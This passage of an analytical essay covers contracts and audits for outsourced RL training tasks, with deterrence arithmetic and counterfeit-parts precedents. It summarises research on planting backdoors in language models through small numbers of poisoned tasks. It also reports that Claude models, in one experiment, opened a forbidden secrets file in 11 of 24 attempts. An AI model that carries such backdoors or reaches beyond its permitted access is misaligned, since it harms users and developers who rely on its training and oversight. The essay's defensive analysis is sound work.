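Reviewers also accuse some innocent people of cheating. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors break a ban on AI, and reviewers correctly identify 70 of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the other 900. Of the 115 people accused, 45 (39%) would be innocent. If an appeal cleared 90% of the innocent and 5% of the guilty, about 6% of those dismissed would be innocent.

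An appeal is unlikely to work well if the accused contractors don't know what they have to answer. They can only complain, like the Handshake AI workers whose accounts were suspended without warning. The secrecy rule in Cox's article has a purpose, but a supplier can keep its list of warning signs private and still show contractors the evidence against them, such as a record of a three-hour task logged as solved in four minutes. It could also ask them to do a similar task while someone watches.

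In the EU, it may be illegal for a platform to suspend a worker's account or refuse to pay for work without explaining why. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms that use automated systems to make or support these decisions to give written reasons for them. The worker can also ask for a human review. The directive might not cover a decision based entirely on human reviewers' suspicions.

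### Tasks written by models

When a model writes the tasks, incentives can work only on the people who choose the model, write its instructions and approve its output, because the model itself has no fee, job or reputation to lose.

Automation also makes shortcuts more profitable. Honest work in the invented contract costs the supplier $670 per task. If a model could produce a plausible but untested task for $20, the supplier would save $650 instead of $400, and the penalty needed to deter it would rise from $28,600 to about $46,400. An extrapolated refund, which costs the supplier $700 on average for each bad task, would only just outweigh the saving.

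On the other hand, a model that follows one set of instructions is likely to repeat its mistakes. Forty inspections can easily reveal a fault that affects a tenth of the batch, and the supplier may be able to repair every copy with one script. Independent human errors are harder to fix because each is different. But an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes that the AI writer makes, so human inspectors should still check some tasks without seeing the reviewer's verdict.

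The people who approve the tasks need checking most. Someone who reads hundreds of similar, mostly sound tasks will be tempted to approve them without reading carefully, and planted faults are a good way to measure how often that happens. The contract should also treat a change in the model that writes tasks like a change of staff. Clean results from one model are weak evidence that its successor's tasks are sound, so the buyer should inspect a new pilot batch after a switch.

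### Passing duties down the chain

The buyer has no contract with the people who write the tasks, but it can require the supplier to include certain terms in its agreements with them and to make any subcontractor do the same.

American defence manufacturers have had to do this for electronic parts. In 2012, a Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the military supply chain, many of which had passed through several dealers. Under the rules that followed, large contractors must be able to trace parts back to the original manufacturer. They must also require every subcontractor that buys, sells or tests parts, at any level, to follow the rules for detecting and avoiding counterfeits. A contractor generally can't charge the government for replacing a counterfeit unless it had an approved detection system, obtained the part through permitted channels and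 reported the problem promptly. The rules reward careful checks and prompt reporting, as the penalties proposed earlier for task suppliers would.

The records could follow the rule for children's products. After the toy recalls of 2007, Congress required these products to carry marks that let the maker trace where, when and in which batch it made them. Each RL task could come with a record of who wrote it, who solved it blind, who attacked the grader, and which AI models they used. The supplier should replace names with codes and keep the key, so that a leak from the buyer doesn't expose thousands of people.

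Such records help inspectors find far more shortcuts in follow-up inspections. Suppose 20 of the 200 contractors took shortcuts on all their tasks, so that 10% of the batch is bad, and the 40 random inspections expose three of them. The buyer can then inspect the other nine tasks by each of those three. Inspectors would recognise about 19 shortcuts in these 27 tasks, compared with about two in 27 chosen at random. The buyer must leave the 19 out of any extrapolated refund, because it did not choose those tasks at random, but it can charge for them individually if the contract allows it.

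Contractors can lend or sell their accounts, so these records may not show who did the work. The buyer's right to inspect contracts and payments should therefore cover the records as well. The buyer could draw ten contractor codes at random and ask for the matching agreements, payments and activity logs. Suppliers may fear that the buyer will use this information to hire their experts directly, so an outside auditor whom the supplier did not choose could examine the papers and report only whether they match. The buyer should avoid dictating the contractors' hours and methods, because a court might then treat it as a joint employer.

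Payment records can reveal problems before anyone opens a task. An expert paid $20 for a task that the buyer bought for $1,000 probably did not spend a day on it.

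## Suppliers who want to do harm

The penalties discussed so far only have to outweigh the money a supplier or contractor saves by doing less work. Someone who tampers with tasks on purpose may save nothing and instead be rewarded by someone outside the contract. A competitor might pay for a fault that spoils the developer's next model, or a state might pay for a hidden weakness it can use once the model is on sale.

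### A payoff from outside the contract

The deterrence condition then has an extra term:

chance of a finding × penalty ≥ saving + outside payoff.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service offers the supplier in the invented contract $5 million to hide five tampered tasks among the 2,000 (both figures are illustrative). With 40 inspections and a 70% catch rate, the buyer has a 6.8% chance of finding at least one of the five. The supplier would save only $2,000 by skimping on five tasks, which is negligible next to the bribe. To offset the bribe, the penalty would have to be $5 million / 0.068, or about $74 million, 37 times the contract's value. If the service pays only when the tampering goes unnoticed, the required penalty falls to about $69 million.

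No start-up could pay such a penalty, and a court would be unlikely to enforce it. A more realistic penalty for proven tampering is the loss of the supplier's $1 million holdback and future business worth $2.7 million. A 6.8% chance of losing $3.7 million is an expected loss of about $250,000, so any larger bribe would leave the supplier better off on average.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five tampered tasks, the buyer would have to audit about 64% of the batch, or nearly 1,290 tasks, at a cost of $1.3 million. This assumes that inspectors recognise tampering as often as they recognise shortcuts, even though a saboteur tries to make a task look sound. If inspectors recognised only 10% of tampered tasks, they would have a 41% chance of finding one even if they inspected the entire batch.

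### How many tampered tasks it takes

The most worrying kind of tampered task would train a backdoor into the model, which is harmful behavior that appears only in special circumstances, such as when a message contains a certain phrase. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) considers one that sends users' questions to an outsider and, while training continues, leaks information about the developer's RL environments. A supplier could also attack the developer more directly, because an environment is software that runs on the developer's computers.

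A small number of tampered items can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor in each that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 tampered documents did this reliably at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, success also depended on the number of tampered examples rather than their share of the data, so a developer can't count on buying more clean tasks to prevent a backdoor.

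Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, tested an attack closer to one a task supplier could make. They used about 200 tampered tasks, roughly 2% of the training data, to plant a backdoor through RL that undid much of a model's safety training. They did this without touching the grader or noticeably changing the model's scores on ordinary tests.

These results need some caution. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that gibberish is a much simpler goal than stealing data, and that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was far smaller than the leading ones. Guo and colleagues used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Neither experiment shows that five tasks would be enough. (The counts are also hard to compare, since a model attempts an RL task dozens of times.)

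The table gives the chance that 40 inspections find at least one tampered task, and the penalty that would outweigh a $5 million payoff.

| Tampered tasks | Chance of a finding, 70% catch rate | Penalty needed | Chance of a finding, 10% catch rate | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8% | $74 million | 1.0% | $502 million |
| 20 | 24.5% | $20 million | 3.9% | $127 million |
| 200 | 94.5% | $5.3 million | 33.1% | $15 million |

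If an attacker really needs 200 tasks and inspectors can recognise them, an ordinary audit is a good defence. Spreading them over ten batches would barely help the attacker, because a buyer who inspects 40 tasks from each batch would still have a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 200 by the end. But the buyer might already have trained on the earlier batches by then.

Further training may not repair the damage. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* finds that harmless RL can make an existing backdoor stronger. A developer that discovers tampered tasks late may therefore have to return to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on them. To identify that copy, the developer needs to know which training runs used which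 tasks.

### Making entry expensive

A cost that a hostile supplier must pay before selling anything deters it much more than a penalty of the same size, because the supplier is certain to pay the cost. With a 6.8% chance of a finding, $1 of entry cost deters as much as about $15 of penalty.

Suppose a hostile firm must spend $2 million on staff, premises and a convincing record before it can bid, and the buyer's checks then turn away 60% of such firms. Its expected payoff is 40% of $5 million, or $2 million, so it no longer expects a profit. But an honest start-up can't spend $2 million to win a contract with a gross margin of $660,000. Checks are therefore useful if they add little to an honest firm's costs but are expensive for a front company to pass.

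In identity and ownership checks, a genuine founder can easily name the firm's investors and past employers and show where its money came from, while someone acting for a hidden owner has to invent these details and keep them consistent. Foreign customers alone are weak evidence of bad intent, since suppliers can have legitimate business abroad, as the reported sales to Chinese labs illustrate. An attacker could also buy a supplier that has already passed the checks, so the contract should require notice of any change of ownership and let the buyer repeat them.

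A $1 million bond does little to deter a hostile supplier directly, because a 6.8% chance of losing it costs the supplier only $68,000 on average. The bond is useful mainly because a bank or insurer will investigate the firm's owners before agreeing to it, since misjudging the firm could lose it money.

Small first orders limit how many tampered tasks a new supplier can plant. Inspecting every task in a first delivery of 100 would cost the buyer $100,000, and at a 70% catch rate the buyer would almost certainly catch at least one of five tampered tasks. A patient attacker would deliver honest work first and earn a normal profit on it. Still, the delay gives the buyer months of payments, tax filings and dealings with real people to check, and the attacker may run out of money or patience.

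### Records and criminal law

If these barriers fail, the buyer needs to find out who made the tampered tasks and where the tasks went. Besides the records of who worked on each task, the supplier should keep every version of it and a log of everyone who opened or changed the files. The contract should let the buyer's investigators copy these records and interview staff, and should forbid the supplier from deleting anything once it learns that tampering is suspected. These duties must continue after the contract ends. The records may be lost if the supplier closes, so it could deposit encrypted copies with an independent custodian in advance.

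*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes environments in which each task has a version number, a list of changes and a canary string. When a model attempts a task, a program outside its reach digitally signs a record of every command, so that later edits can be detected and anyone with the record can recalculate the score. In one task, Claude models had to replace a leaked access key in a simulated cloud service. In 11 of 24 attempts, they opened another service's secrets file, which the rules forbade. A grader that checked only the final result would have missed this, but the record contained the command each time.

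The same system blocks and records the model's outgoing network requests, which would also make it harder for a tampered environment to leak data through the model. The signatures protect the record of an attempt, but a grader written to reward the wrong behaviour would still produce a valid record. The experiment doesn't test whether such records discourage suppliers from tampering. Ghosh's company, Cygnux Labs, licenses more tasks of this kind commercially.

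Punishment is best left to criminal law, which can imprison people who can't pay a penalty. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, and stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15. A founder who is willing to let a company go bankrupt may not risk prison for $5 million. The threat of prison is much less of a deterrent to an official in a country that won't extradite its own agents. The developer can help prosecutors by preserving the original files and reporting its suspicions early, before it warns the supplier.

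### When the supplier is a victim

A tampered task may come from a supplier that did nothing wrong. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who produce training data, though they note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of attacks through public websites. Some contractors may do harm without being paid by an outsider, like the one who said they deliberately chose the worst answers. An intruder could also change tasks after the contractors have finished, and might get in through somebody else's software, where the Mercor breach began.

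The buyer's penalties don't deter these people. Suppose someone offers $100,000 to one of the 200 contractors in the earlier example to tamper with all ten of their tasks. Even if the supplier inspected one task from each contractor, the contractor's expected loss from being caught would be $10,500, far below the bribe.

A limit on how many tasks one person can write is more useful. If a backdoor takes 200 tampered tasks and each person can write at most 10, an attacker who works through contractors must recruit 20 of them. If each independently has a 10% chance of reporting the offer, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But an intruder with access to the supplier's storage could alter all 2,000 tasks at once, so the supplier also needs to control who can change finished files.

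A penalty on the supplier can encourage it to take such precautions, but the penalty for bad tasks is a poor choice because it can be too small. Suppose security measures cost $50,000 per batch and reduce the chance that a contractor tampers with ten tasks from 2% to 0.5%. If tampering would cost the buyer $10 million, the measures are worth $150,000 to the buyer. But at $28,600 per caught task, they save the supplier an average of only $60 in penalties, so it won't pay for them.

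The buyer can check the supplier's security measures directly. If an outside security test would detect missing measures 80% of the time, a $62,500 penalty is enough to make them worth the supplier's money. This penalty should apply whether or not anyone has tampered with the tasks. A large charge for a break-in would give the supplier a reason to hide it, so it is better to charge for late notice, which encourages disclosure.

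The US government has penalised a defence supplier in a similar way. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that the aerospace contractor ILC agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act that it had failed to meet the cybersecurity standards in its contracts. ILC did not admit liability, and its parent company said it had fixed the problems before the settlement. The case gives other contractors a reason to check their own security, though one settlement isn't enough to tell how many do.

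Investigators also need a way to tell whether a supplier is a victim or a culprit, since a malicious supplier can blame an invented intruder. The buyer could store a digital fingerprint of each task when the contractor submits it, when the supplier approves it and at delivery. If the file was sound at submission and changed after approval, suspicion falls on someone with access to the supplier's systems. If it was already bad at submission, suspicion falls on the contractor or someone using the contractor's account. A supplier that reported the problem promptly and kept its records should have to replace the tasks and help the investigation, but not pay the penalties for deliberate wrongdoing.

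### Counterfeit parts in American weapons

The closest precedent in manufacturing is the American effort to keep counterfeit electronic parts out of weapons. *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, shows how easy it was to sell fakes before the current rules. GAO set up a fictitious company and bought 16 military-grade parts from vendors on internet platforms. None was legitimate, and the vendors even supplied parts for part numbers that match no authentic product.

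The rules that followed are in the DFARS, the Pentagon's purchasing regulations. One clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System (2023)*, requires large contractors to choose inspections based on how likely a part is to be fake, how likely an inspection is to detect it, and how much harm a fake could do. They must report suspected counterfeits to the government and to a database shared with industry. They must quarantine the parts and can't return them to the seller unless they prove authentic.

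The rules on sources work as a kind of entry check. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, which took effect in February 2026 and kept this system, contractors must buy from the original manufacturer or its authorised sellers if the part is in production or in stock there. Otherwise they may approve another supplier, but they take responsibility for the authenticity of its parts, and the government can audit their choice. Parts from anywhere else need extra testing and a notice to the government. (The 2026 text is an interim version, and *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* says that formal rulemaking will follow.)

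An AI developer could copy much of this. It could let a supplier use contractors and subcontractors it has vetted, hold the supplier responsible for them, and require a full inspection of work from anyone else. Quarantine matters especially because if the developer returned a bad batch, as buyers ordinarily do, a hostile supplier could sell the tampered tasks to another developer. The developer should also choose some inspections by risk, for example by checking more tasks from new contractors, while keeping the random draw so that nobody can be sure of avoiding inspection.

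The evidence on how the rules have worked is mixed. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeits in the shared database for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, most of them from the first two years. Officials and contractors attributed the later decline partly to choosing distributors more carefully, which is plausible, since 88% of the suppliers named in the reports were independent distributors. All seven contractors GAO interviewed had systems for detecting fakes.

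But fewer reports don't necessarily mean fewer fakes. The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90% of the military's repair parts, submitted only nine reports in the five years. A private database run by the company ERAI received more than 4,000 over roughly the same period. That database also covers commercial buyers, but ERAI and government officials attributed the difference largely to its anonymous reporting. Almost half of the reports in the official database did not name the supplier. Some contractors feared that suppliers would sue them over mistaken reports, even though the law gave them some protection. The government also did not share 29 of its own 43 reports with industry.

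Criminal investigations caused further delay because the Defense Logistics Agency did not label a part as counterfeit until they finished, which could take five to seven years. Investigators told GAO that they rarely needed such information withheld and that warnings took priority when safety was at stake. An AI developer that found a tampered task would also have to choose between secrecy and warning others. It could send other developers the task's fingerprint through an independent body that hides who reported it, without naming or accusing the supplier.

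Four of the seven contractors said that some subcontractors resisted the rules, and some warned that low-risk commercial suppliers might stop working for the government. A small AI developer with strict entry checks could likewise lose good suppliers to a less demanding customer.

More recent figures suggest that counterfeiting remains common. ERAI received reports of 1,055 suspect or faulty parts in 2024, the most since 2015, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*. The number fell to 748 in 2025, but Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* explains that a single batch of 248 parts had inflated the 2024 total. ERAI's reports come from around the world and many industries, so they can't show whether the American rules work.

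The 2025 report also found that 24% of the suspected counterfeits had passed electrical testing and only 12% had failed it, with no result reported for the rest. A fake part can work correctly on the test bench, just as a tampered task can pass every automatic check. But inspectors of electronic parts can often compare a suspect chip with a genuine one, while a new RL task has no original. Most counterfeiters presumably want to sell a cheap part at a high price. They resemble the opportunist more than the saboteur, so success against them would be weak evidence that similar rules could stop a state.

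The Pentagon has also failed to use remedies it already had. POGO's *Pentagon Must Improve Oversight of Defective Spare Parts* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the Defense Logistics Agency had passed up more than $12 million in refunds for defective spare parts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* reports a similar finding about the Air Force, which lacked adequate guidance on claiming restitution. In March 2026 the inspector general published a similar audit of the Navy, and one of its three recommendations was still unresolved. A developer that negotiates bonds and inspection rights should decide in advance who will use them, and how soon after a suspicious finding.
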